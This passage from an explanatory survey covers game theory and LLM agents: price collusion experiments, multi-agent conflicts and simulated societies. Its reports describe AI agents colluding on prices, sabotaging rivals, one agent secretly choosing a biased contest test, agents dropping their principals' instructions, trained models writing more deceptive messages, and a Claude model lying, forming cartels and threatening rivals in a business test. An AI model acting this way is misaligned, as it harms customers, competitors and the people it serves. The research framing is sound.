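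Ana's program would not cooperate with one that differed by even a single space. A less strict program could run the other program to find out what it does, but if both did this, each would wait for the other forever. One solution is for each program to hold one flat in, say, 10 per cent of cases without running the other, and otherwise to run the other program and copy its choice. Eventually one of the nested runs holds one flat without running another program, and the process ends. Two such programs always hold one flat each. If Ben instead submitted a program that always holds several, he would get 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 300 = 320, which is less than the 400 he would get by submitting the same kind of program as Ana.

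This method doesn't suit current AI agents well, because nobody can read a strategy from a language model's billions of numerical weights, and the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. Ben could also show Ana's agent one program and run another, so the method requires a reliable way to check which program is running. Readable code would also help agents cooperate at other people's expense. Eight shops could submit programs that charge $30 only if all the others do, and this would work however little the shops valued future profits.

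Pricing software already provides a weaker form of commitment. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) points out that algorithms respond quickly to rivals and that sellers replace them much less often than the algorithms change prices. A seller is committed to its algorithm's rule until it replaces the algorithm. If a shop's algorithm instantly matches any lower price, a rival that cuts its price from $30 to $29 wins no customers and earns $4,500 a week instead of $5,000. In a model from *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), even a simple linear response to the other firm's price can keep prices high.

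Commitments can also prevent agreement. Suppose a flat is worth $300 a month more to Ana than the lowest rent a landlord would accept. If only the landlord's agent can commit to a price, it can demand almost all of the $300, and Ana's agent does best to agree. If both agents commit at the same time to keeping $200 each for their own side, there is no deal and both sides lose. So the ability to make credible commitments supports cooperation only if agents use it to make promises rather than demands, or if something stops them from committing too early.

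### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a 2026 survey of game-theoretic approaches to alignment, Cai and colleagues find that methods such as Nash learning have the strongest guarantees. In these methods, two versions of a chatbot compete, and the game is constant-sum because one version's wins are the other's losses. If training penalizes both versions for drifting from the starting model and limits them to answers that model could have given, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

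Developers can also measure how far a model is from the equilibrium using the duality gap, which is the best result any rival could get against the model minus the worst result the model could get against any rival. In the example of the residents whose preferences formed a cycle, ignoring the penalty, a chatbot that always gives answer B loses 65 per cent of its comparisons to one that always gives A, so its gap is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The equilibrium mixture of answers has a gap of 0. Some training methods are guaranteed to approach the equilibrium only on average over the whole of training, while others are guaranteed to do so with the final model, which is the one people will use.

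None of this shows that people's preferences are wise or that the model predicts them correctly. It also doesn't extend to a whole society. Landlords and tenants, for example, can all gain or all lose at once, so their game is not constant-sum and may have many equilibria of very different quality. At an equilibrium of such a game, no agent can gain by changing strategy alone, but several may gain by changing together. Cai and colleagues note that research on social interaction and long-term change has weaker formal guarantees than research on learning preferences, and that many methods depend on assumptions that are hard to meet in practice.

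### Three objections

Modellers can fairly be criticised for guessing the payoffs, but this matters more in some models than in others. Ana and Ben face a social dilemma whenever an extra hold benefits one tenant but harms the other more, so the exact figures are unimportant. But the advice from the race model reverses at particular levels of risk, and nobody knows the risk. If experts' estimates ran from 10 to 90 per cent, they would cover all three of the model's answers about a short race. Han and colleagues built the model because data on such races were hard to get. A government can use it to work out what it would need to find out, but can't rely on it alone to decide whether to regulate.

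The problem of many equilibria is more serious. If two shops put a weight of at least 0.5 on the future, they can sustain any price from $20 to $30, so the theory allows both fierce competition and monopoly. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that it doesn't predict which will emerge. For the same reason, the theory gives no reason to think collective alignment is impossible. If the ten tenants' agents are patient and can see one another's searches, the tenants' best outcome is an equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which they lose two thirds of its value. Trivedi and colleagues consider the choice between equilibria the central problem. They argue that small details, such as when and how widely developers release a system, can determine which equilibrium a society reaches, and that it may be unable to leave a bad one.

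Finally, real agents may not optimise. Models based on copying and learning partly answer this objection, because their players need not be rational, and they also give some indication of which equilibrium a population will reach. But they assume instead that players learn in particular ways. Simulated developers copy whoever earns most, and Frick's algorithms needed tens of thousands of periods of practice. A language model starts a negotiation with habits from its training and may play only once, so researchers have to measure how it behaves in these games.

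## Do AI agents behave as game theory predicts?

Game theory allows sellers who care enough about the future to charge any price from cost to the monopoly price, so an experiment in which two AI sellers charge a high price neither confirms nor refutes the theory. Its testable predictions are about how behavior changes with conditions. Prices should fall if sellers become less patient, more of them compete, or they can't see one another's prices. Agents that share a resource should overuse it unless they can agree on limits and notice who breaks them.

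### Sellers that avoid price wars

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning algorithms could learn to keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Some doubted that firms would use such algorithms, which need long, costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit. Language models need no extra training, so *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the same market.

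Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Nobody suggested colluding or told them that the rival was a computer. The two products differed slightly, so a seller that charged more lost only some of its customers. If each unit costs $1, the Nash equilibrium of a single round is a price of $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92.

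The agents quickly and consistently settled on prices above the competitive level. They also punished price cuts, but more mildly than the shops in the smoke-alarm example, which charged $20 forever. When one agent cut its price, its rival lowered its own for several rounds, and the effect gradually faded.

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose again. The agent then charged substantially more. Fear of a price war can therefore raise prices, but it is probably not the whole explanation, since only 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences the agents wrote mentioned one.

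GPT-4 is now obsolete, but Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The newer model still charged well above the competitive price, with an average of $1.79 and a median of $1.72.

Anthropic put three to eight agents into a similar game in 2026. All had the same costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but fierce competition between sellers with identical costs would also lead to identical prices. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were, which models it used or how many times it ran the game, so the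 result without the channel is weaker evidence.

Sellers can also collude without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market among themselves.

### Patience and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the theory's predictions about changes more directly in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used a similar market and agents running on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They ran each version of the experiment ten times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run.

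Each agent's instructions specified how much weight to put on the next round's profit. Two patient agents, with a weight of 0.95, charged $1.80 on average, and two impatient agents, with a weight of 0, charged about $1.47. Both results fit the theory. When a patient agent met an impatient one, the average was $1.62. Some of the increase over $1.47 can occur without collusion, because a seller that cares only about the current round earns most by charging about $1.55 when its rival charges $1.65, as the patient agent did in one typical run.

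Prices should also fall when more sellers compete. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But they compare every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. As sellers join this kind of market, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises. The table shows both prices, recalculated with the standard demand formula for this market.

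| Patient sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Amount above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, although agents might also choose $2.00 because it is a round number. Five sellers never settled on a common price, so the figure for them is the lowest price in the last round, which was still well above the competitive level. As the theory predicts, the larger group found it harder to coordinate, but even five sellers did not compete fully. Anthropic's groups of up to eight also colluded when they could talk, which suggests that part of the difficulty is finding a price that everyone accepts.

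The effect of mixing different kinds of seller depended on which kinds were mixed. A language model and a Q-learning algorithm never settled on a shared price, and prices stayed 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. A larger and a smaller language model, with the larger leading and the smaller following, took more than twice as long to settle as two identical models but ended at almost the same high price.

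### What sellers can see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market like the one for smoke alarms, in which every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. They first tested seven ordinary learning algorithms against one another. Most pairs ended up charging close to cost, though some took millions of rounds.

Language models behaved differently depending on how the researchers connected them to the market. In one set-up, the agent saw the prices from recent rounds, including its rival's, and chose a new price each round. When two such agents competed, buyers kept only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. In another set-up, the agent saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it gave a list of prices with the probability of using each. When two of these agents competed, prices fell almost to cost and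 buyers kept 95 per cent of the gains.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the features one at a time in a market like Fish and colleagues'. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agents chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the round-by-round history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the actual and competitive prices. When Keppo and colleagues hid one seller's prices from the other, the average price similarly fell from 22 to 7 per cent above the competitive level. These results support the prediction that collusion depends on monitoring.

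But hiding prices did not always lead to competitive pricing. In one run, an agent that could see its rival's recent prices competed against one that couldn't. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The market price rose and fell in cycles but stayed well above cost, and the agent with less information took 71 per cent of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

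When each agent could see the other's prices, one stayed at the highest permitted price for the last 100 rounds while the other undercut it slightly in a third of them. The undercutting agent took 66 per cent of the profit. A seller using the threat of permanent punishment would have started a price war after the first undercut, but the undercut agent never retaliated. The experiment ran only once, so it shows that such an arrangement is possible but not how often agents reach one.

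### Shared resources and shared code

Anthropic's agents flooded the job queue with requests, broadly as the listing-service model predicts. But the agents had no other way to coordinate, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept an agreement to make fewer requests.

The prediction that waste grows with the number of agents also has some support. In the game-building experiments, Anthropic varied group size from 10 to 80 agents. Larger groups completed a smaller share of the changes their members proposed, and this share fell most steeply with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents all wanted the same game, so their problem was miscoordination.

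Agents did better when their work hardly overlapped. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They built tools, specialised and found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. But the agents with the forum processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, they found flaws at about the same rate per amount of text processed.

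Another Anthropic experiment bears on the argument that copies should cooperate because they make the same choice. Agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all adopted the same strategy, then all stopped cooperating at the same time and lost much of their reward. The copies made the same choice, as the argument assumes, but they chose to defect. Anthropic gives no further details, so it is unclear whether the agents knew when the game would end, which could have given them a reason to defect.

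### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the experiment in which agents sabotaged one another's work, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Whichever model was used, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time, and sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the agents never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

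Game theory can explain both the fighting and the truces. Fighting harmed all three agents, so they could all gain by choosing the language another way. But an agent that thinks its rival is malicious has little reason to offer a deal. Truces became possible when agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions. They then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers accepted the result. This was a form of commitment, though not a neutral one, since one agent privately looked for a test that would seem fair but favour its own language.

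The final outcomes make the most capable models look better than they were, because Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview often locked the others out before making peace, and these runs can still count as truces. Anthropic concludes that a model's ability to settle conflicts does not simply rise with its other abilities, because a more capable model can also use force sooner.

A truce may also mean that an agent abandons its principal's instructions. An agent that gave up after losing the contest helped the group, but its principal had not agreed to the contest. Asking a person with authority over all the agents to decide avoids this problem, but people whose agents compete for flats usually have no common manager.

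### Competing for approval

Agents also compete for people's attention and votes. If audiences can't tell true claims from false ones, selection should favour whichever messages win that attention and those votes, including false ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

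For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different backgrounds, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more messages like the winner. In a second version of the method, shown in the table, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

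| Task | Model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

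Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The trained models also used more populist language in election messages and more often encouraged unsafe behaviour on social media. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more comparisons while spreading less disinformation.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look worse than the detailed results do. It compares a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 per cent raised deception by 5.7 per cent. The "increase in sales" is also the amount by which the share of comparisons won exceeded 50 per cent, since every simulated customer had to choose one of two pitches.

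El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), so the gain did not depend on simulated customers. But neither the people nor the simulated audiences could return a faulty product or remember who had lied. The experiment therefore left out reputations, which repeated-game theory predicts would discourage deception.

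### Pricing outside the laboratory

Firms have begun to use language models to set prices. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The faster growth may reflect better pricing or differences between the firms, and is not by itself evidence of collusion. According to Keppo and colleagues, there is little public data on pricing by language models because the practice is so recent.

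The best field evidence is still about older software. Margins at German petrol stations rose where competing stations had all adopted pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues connect this to their finding that different kinds of algorithm struggle to collude. That finding should be treated with caution, because prices often stayed high when Bichler and colleagues paired different language models.

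The first seller to use a language model might lower prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw only summaries of their own results competed against four ordinary learning algorithms over 2,000 rounds and earned 71 to 72 per cent of the profit, mainly by undercutting them. A seller could therefore have a good reason to adopt such an agent even with no hope of collusion. If its rivals then adopted agents that could see and respond to every price, the market might become less competitive, which a regulator that studied only the first adopter would miss.

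### How much depends on instructions and training

Game theory predicted how behaviour would change better than it predicted what agents would do in a particular game. As predicted, impatience and hidden prices usually weakened collusion, and unregulated demand overwhelmed a shared system. But the theory didn't predict that one seller would tolerate repeated undercutting, or that copies would defect together. It also can't explain why agents with the same payoffs behaved differently after small changes to their instructions.

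Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 pricing agents one of two sets of instructions. The first repeated the goal of maximising profit, and the second added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Agents with the first set charged substantially more and earned close to monopoly profits. Agents with either set already agreed that undercutting increases sales, so the extra sentence gave them no new information. It seems to have lowered prices by drawing their attention to undercutting.

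The same thing happened in auctions in which two agents bid for an item that both valued equally. The competitive prediction is that each bids the item's full value and makes no profit. Agents earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average when their instructions stressed that low bids are more profitable, and 0.6 per cent when their instructions stressed that high bids win more often.

When Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, the average price fell only from $1.69 to $1.68. This need not contradict the prediction about patience, because the agents weren't told how much better sooner was. The threshold for two shops in the smoke-alarm market was only 0.5, so mild impatience shouldn't make sellers compete. Keppo and colleagues got a clear effect by telling agents to ignore the future entirely.

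Agents may also behave as the theory predicts because they have read about it. Keppo and colleagues note that language models learn from text that includes economics textbooks. The market used in both their study and that of Fish and colleagues has also appeared in many papers since 2020. Fish and colleagues partly guarded against memorised answers by multiplying all the prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 and by not telling agents how demand worked. The agents therefore probably didn't remember the right price, but they may still have learned from their reading to avoid price wars. Nobody has traced that tendency to particular training data.

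Later training can change behaviour much more directly. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to be more resistant to hostile agents, it began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed this training combined with other training on business tasks, and when it left both out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The rules of the test had not changed, so a prediction based only on its payoffs would have missed both the cartels and their disappearance.

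## How are simulated societies built and used?

A simulated society is an agent-based model in which language models play the individuals. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many simulated individuals follow rules and the researcher observes what happens to the group. Researchers can use one to study a town, where thousands of people differ, remember one another and keep adapting. Experiments on pricing or sabotage put a few AI agents into a fixed game, but nobody could write down a payoff table for a whole town. Researchers usually call the simulated individuals "agents" even when they represent people.

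### Segregation that nobody chose

One of the best-known agent-based models needs only coins and squared paper. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 208 squares. Each counter stood for a person, whose neighbours were the people on the eight surrounding squares. He then followed three steps:

1. Find the people who are discontented because fewer than half of their neighbours share their colour.
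2. Move each of them to the nearest empty square where at least half would.
3. Repeat, because every move can upset people who were content, until nobody wants to move.

At the start, about half of the average person's neighbours shared their colour. By the end of one run, about four fifths did, and the number of people with no neighbours of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. Nobody had wanted this outcome, and a checkerboard pattern would also have satisfied everybody, but people moving one at a time didn't find it.

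Because the rules were simple, Schelling could change one at a time to see the effect. When people wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, there was little segregation. When they wanted three neighbours like themselves and didn't care who else lived nearby, there was nearly as much segregation as under the original rules. Clusters still formed when people moved in a different order, but in different places.

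Schelling called an earlier version, which placed people in a single line, "too abstract and artificial" to show how people really choose houses. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a web page that highly praises the model, says it has nothing to do with the actual origins of racial segregation in America. The model shows that mild preferences can produce strong segregation, but not that they did so in any particular city.

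### What language models add and what they cost

Schelling's model can't represent a resident who complains about a landlord, spreads a rumour or persuades a neighbour to stay. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, note that reasoning, interpretation and conversation are hard to represent with simple rules. Language models can imitate all three because they learned from text people wrote. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) gives gossip and the negotiation of social norms as examples of behaviour that was previously too difficult to simulate.

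Anyone can trace a cluster on Schelling's board back to his rules, but the behavior of people simulated with a language model is harder to explain. If a simulated tenant moves out, the cause may be her life story, the wording of the prompt or something in the model's training, and the reason she gives may not be the real one. Larooij and Törnberg describe such simulated people as black boxes that may carry hidden biases. These simulations are also slow. A run with 500 simulated users took several hours, which limited how many variations the researchers could try.

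### Giving simulated people a past and a plan

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Smallville, a simulated town with 25 residents, all controlled by GPT-3.5. Later projects have tried to extend the design to much larger populations.

Each resident began with a persona, a description of the person the model should play. Park and colleagues invented a paragraph about each one, describing, for example, a pharmacist who loves his family and discusses local politics with a colleague. Larooij and Törnberg instead took age, income, religion, politics and other details from a survey of American voters, then had a language model add jobs and hobbies. The survey makes the mix of people realistic, but the jobs and hobbies are still invented.

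Everything a Smallville resident did or noticed went into a written memory. This soon became too long for the model to read, so a program scored each memory and passed on only the best:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour since the program last retrieved the memory, so it falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each new memory, such as 2 for tidying a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them.

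Suppose a simulated tenant gets a letter about her rent. Her memory of this morning's breakfast might score 1 for recency and 0 for the other two parts, for a total of 1. Her memory of a rent increase two weeks ago might score 0 for recency and 1 for each of the other parts, for a total of 2, so that memory is more likely to reach the model.

Retrieving memories was not enough for good judgement. When Park and colleagues asked a simulated student called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the neighbour he saw most often, though the two hardly talked. The researchers therefore added "reflection". Two or three times a day, the model wrote questions about a resident's latest 100 memories, retrieved memories relevant to each question, and stored its conclusions as new memories. Klaus chose Maria, a fellow student, once his memories included their shared interest in research.

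Residents also needed plans, because without one Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12.30 and again at one. The model outlined each day in five to eight parts, then divided these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When a resident noticed something new, the model decided whether the resident should continue or react, and rewrote the plan if necessary.

Park and colleagues gave one simulated resident, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. Over the next two days Isabella invited people, Maria asked Klaus to come with her, and five residents turned up at the right time. To test the design, the researchers interviewed the residents and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. Memory, reflection and planning each made the answers more believable, but a believable resident does not necessarily behave as a real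 person would.

### Deciding what happens and who goes first

Simulated people need a world that responds to them. Smallville's program stored places and objects as a tree, in which a house contains a kitchen and the kitchen contains a stove. It converted the relevant parts of the tree into text for the model. When a resident made coffee, the program prompted the model for the coffee machine's new state.

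Concordia, a tool for building simulated societies, uses a referee called the game master, named after the storyteller in games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In the description given by *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which compares simulated economies under different systems of government, the simulated people tell the game master what they are trying to do. The game master decides what happens as a result, tells each person what they observe, moves the clock forward and updates a record of important facts. According to *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which introduced Concordia, the simulated people do what seems to fit their identity and experience rather than acting as "rational utility maximizers". A builder therefore doesn't have to give them payoffs, as a game theorist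 would.

A game master saves the builder from programming every possible action. If a simulated tenant offers to repaint a flat in return for lower rent, the game master can decide what happens next. But because it also relies on a language model, it might let two families move into the same flat if each move seemed plausible on its own. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* suggests that builders should program the mechanics that matter to their question and leave the rest to the game master. In a housing simulation, ordinary code should therefore record who has which flat.

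The builder must also decide who acts when. Larooij and Törnberg picked one user at random at each step. In a town with a shortage of flats, a fixed order would give the same tenant first choice every time. If everybody acted at once, the builder would need a rule for when two tenants wanted the same flat.

### From 25 residents to a million users

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulator of social media sites such as X and Reddit that supports up to a million users. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it saves computation by leaving many users inactive at any moment and calling a language model for only some user actions. A recommendation system chooses which posts each user sees. In large runs, misinformation spread, groups polarised and the simulated users showed herd behaviour.

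AgentSociety (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates the everyday lives of more than 10,000 people, spreading the work over many computers. Its builders intended it partly for experiments that test social policies and other changes.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a trade-off between the size of a simulated society and computing power, running time and the accuracy of each individual. Which matters most depends on the research question. A study of how a rumour spreads may need a huge network of crudely simulated users, while a study of why people accept a rent increase may work better with a few hundred tenants simulated in detail.

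### Simulating 1,052 real people

A persona based on age, income and politics describes a type of person rather than an individual. Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville project, later worked with a larger team to simulate individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party.

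Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on society. The interviewer followed a script sociologists had written for another project, but added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then completed a long survey and a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview, and comparing the two rounds showed how consistent their own answers were.

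To simulate a participant, the researchers put the transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person and asked it the same questions. They also made other versions of each participant from demographic facts, a short self-description, survey answers, or the interview and survey together. An earlier analysis used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the current one uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

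The model had to predict four kinds of result:

- answers to questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as religion, family and confidence in institutions;
- scores for five personality traits;
- choices in the games, such as how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund;
- the size of each experiment's effect on the participants as a group, such as how much more harm people saw in an act when they thought it was deliberate.

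The researchers withheld the answers the model had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with interview questions. The model could still find some answers elsewhere in a transcript, and it inferred others. For example, if someone mentioned being a full-time student, it could infer that they probably had no boss.

Interviews and surveys improved predictions of attitudes and personality, but not of choices in the games. This matters for simulating housing in a town of renters, which depends heavily on what people do with money. Each simulated participant also answered alone, so the project simulated a sample of people but not yet a society. Four of the researchers now own stakes in Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

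### Testing changes to social media

The algorithms that rank social media posts affect millions of people, and outsiders can rarely experiment with them. Larooij and Törnberg used a simulated platform to test whether six proposed changes would reduce three problems: people following only their own side, a few users getting most of the attention, and extreme users gaining more influence than moderates.

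The simulated platform had 500 users. At each step, a user could write about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each user saw ten posts, five from users they followed and five from other users. The posts from other users were mostly ones that had been reposted often. The researchers ran each version of the simulation for 10,000 steps and repeated it five times.

They measured political separation with the E–I index,

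(*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*),

where *E* is the number of follows between political groups and *I* the number within them. It runs from −1, when people follow only their own side, to 1, when they follow only others. The unchanged platform averaged −0.84, which means that about 8 per cent of follows crossed between groups. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one person has them all. It averaged 0.83.

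| Change to the platform | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Show posts from strangers in order of time | Much less inequality in followers (0.51), but a stronger link between extreme views and popularity |
| Give less prominence to posts with many reposts | Somewhat less inequality |
| Show more posts from political opponents | Little effect |
| Favour posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | Slightly less separation (−0.74) and a weaker link between extreme views and popularity, but slightly more inequality |
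| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on the three problems |
| Hide biographies | Little effect |

Even the change that best reduced separation between groups raised the share of follows between them only from about 8 to 13 per cent. Larooij and Törnberg made the changes more extreme than a real company would, so they treat the effects as upper limits. They conclude that the problems may come from the way networks grow as people share what provokes them, and not mainly from algorithms.

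They go too far in saying that all three problems arose without a recommendation algorithm, because the unchanged platform favoured posts with many reposts. When they removed this feature, users still followed their own side, but inequality fell sharply. Their results therefore support this claim better for political separation than for inequality. The link between extreme views and popularity was weak from the start, with an average correlation of 0.11 for followers and almost none in one of the five runs.

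In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) asked how a platform could get people to engage more with reliable news. They used OASIS to show 13,835 simulated users 20 feeds each, with 40 real posts from Twitter (now X) in every feed. Each user saw either ordinary feeds or one of four altered versions. The table gives the share of users' likes, comments, reposts and follows that went to news.

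| Feed | Share going to news |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two added, under the names of celebrities | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues suggest that a platform may gain more by moving news up the feed than by adding more of it. The effect of adding posts in their simulation went in the same direction as in an earlier study of real people, but they didn't make this comparison for the much larger effect of moving posts to the top. That effect could partly reflect how language models process text. A person scrolls and stops, while the model received all 40 posts at once and may have given the first few more weight for reasons unrelated to how people read. The result is a good reason to test the change on people, which is how Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations.

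### Simulated people and simulated AI agents

In both social media studies, language models stand for people, so the results depend on how closely the models resemble people. When a language model stands for an AI agent, it may be the same model that a company plans to use. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, a language model entered a market of ordinary pricing algorithms and took most of the profit. The experiment was closer to a product trial than to an imitation. Its results could still be misleading if sellers later used a newer model, gave it different instructions or faced customers unlike the simulated ones.

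Some simulations use models to represent both AI systems and people. In El and Zou's experiment, the models that wrote sales pitches represented AI sellers, and the model that chose between pitches represented customers. A finding that the sellers learned to deceive can be true of the seller models even if real customers would have reacted differently.

Researchers don't always make clear whether they are using a simulated society to study AI models or people. *The Energy Society* (2026) studies cooperation among language-model agents under pressure to survive, and says that such agents can imitate human behaviour. If the agents fail to cooperate, a developer may learn something about the model but little about how people behave in a famine.

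### The rent town as a simulation

Suppose the town wants to know whether a $150 charge for each extra hold would help newcomers find flats. A simulation needs both people, who choose their budgets and accept or reject flats, and their AI agents, which search and bid. The figures in the table are invented.

| Choice | One possible answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same town with and without the charge | Otherwise a change in rents could have another cause |
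| Population | 200 households, 190 flats and 20 landlords | With spare flats, extra holds would do little harm |
| Personas | Interviews with residents and with people hoping to move in | The town's own records would leave out newcomers |
| Models | One for the households, and the products that people actually use for the AI agents | If one model plays everybody, they may all behave alike |
| Instructions | "Find the best flat within this budget" | "Keep several options open" would build in the extra holds |
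| Memory | Earlier searches, rejections and lost deposits | Without it, landlords' agents can't learn to distrust holds |
| Environment | Code tracks flats, holds and money, and a game master handles unusual requests | A careless referee could let one flat twice |
| Order | Everyone acts once a day, in a new random order | A fixed order would favour whoever goes first |
| Length | 180 days, with 20 runs of each version | One run could turn on a lucky early match |
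| Outcome | Rents, empty days and the share of newcomers housed within a month | Average rent could fall while newcomers still find nothing |

A day might begin with Ana telling her AI agent that she can now pay $950 a month. The agent finds two suitable flats and asks to hold both. The program checks that they are available, takes them off the list and, in one version of the town, charges her $150 for the second. When a landlord's agent takes its turn, it sees fewer flats listed and raises a rent from $900 to $930. Ben's agent acts later and finds only the $930 flat. That night, the program adds these events to everyone's memory.

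If the program calls a language model once a day for each household, each household's agent and each landlord's agent, it makes 420 calls a day, so forty runs of 180 days need about three million. The builder could save money by simulating fewer households or by using simple rules for landlords, but either change would add another assumption about the town.

The instructions need particular care because they can build in the behaviour being studied. Schelling specified his counters' preferences, but he didn't instruct them to form clusters. If the builder tells tenants' agents to hold several flats, the simulation can show how those holds affect rents, but it can't show that agents would choose to make them. To test that, the builder could give the agents a goal, count their holds and repeat the runs with different wording. If the charge helps newcomers under only one wording, the result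 reflects the prompt more than the charge.

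## Can simulated societies predict real ones?

A town that simulates a $150 charge on extra holds could check the simulation in three ways. It could compare the simulated Ana's choices with the real Ana's. It could check whether the charge reduces the average number of holds by as much in the simulation as in the real town. Or it could run the simulation for six months and see whether rents, empty flats and newcomers' chances change as they do in the real town, where tenants, landlords and their agents keep reacting to one another.

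Only the last check directly tests what the town wants to know, and a simulation can pass one check and fail another. For example, if the charge makes ten tenants give up their extra holds but the simulation predicts that ten different tenants will, it gets the average effect exactly right even though its predictions are wrong for twenty people.

### Matching individual people

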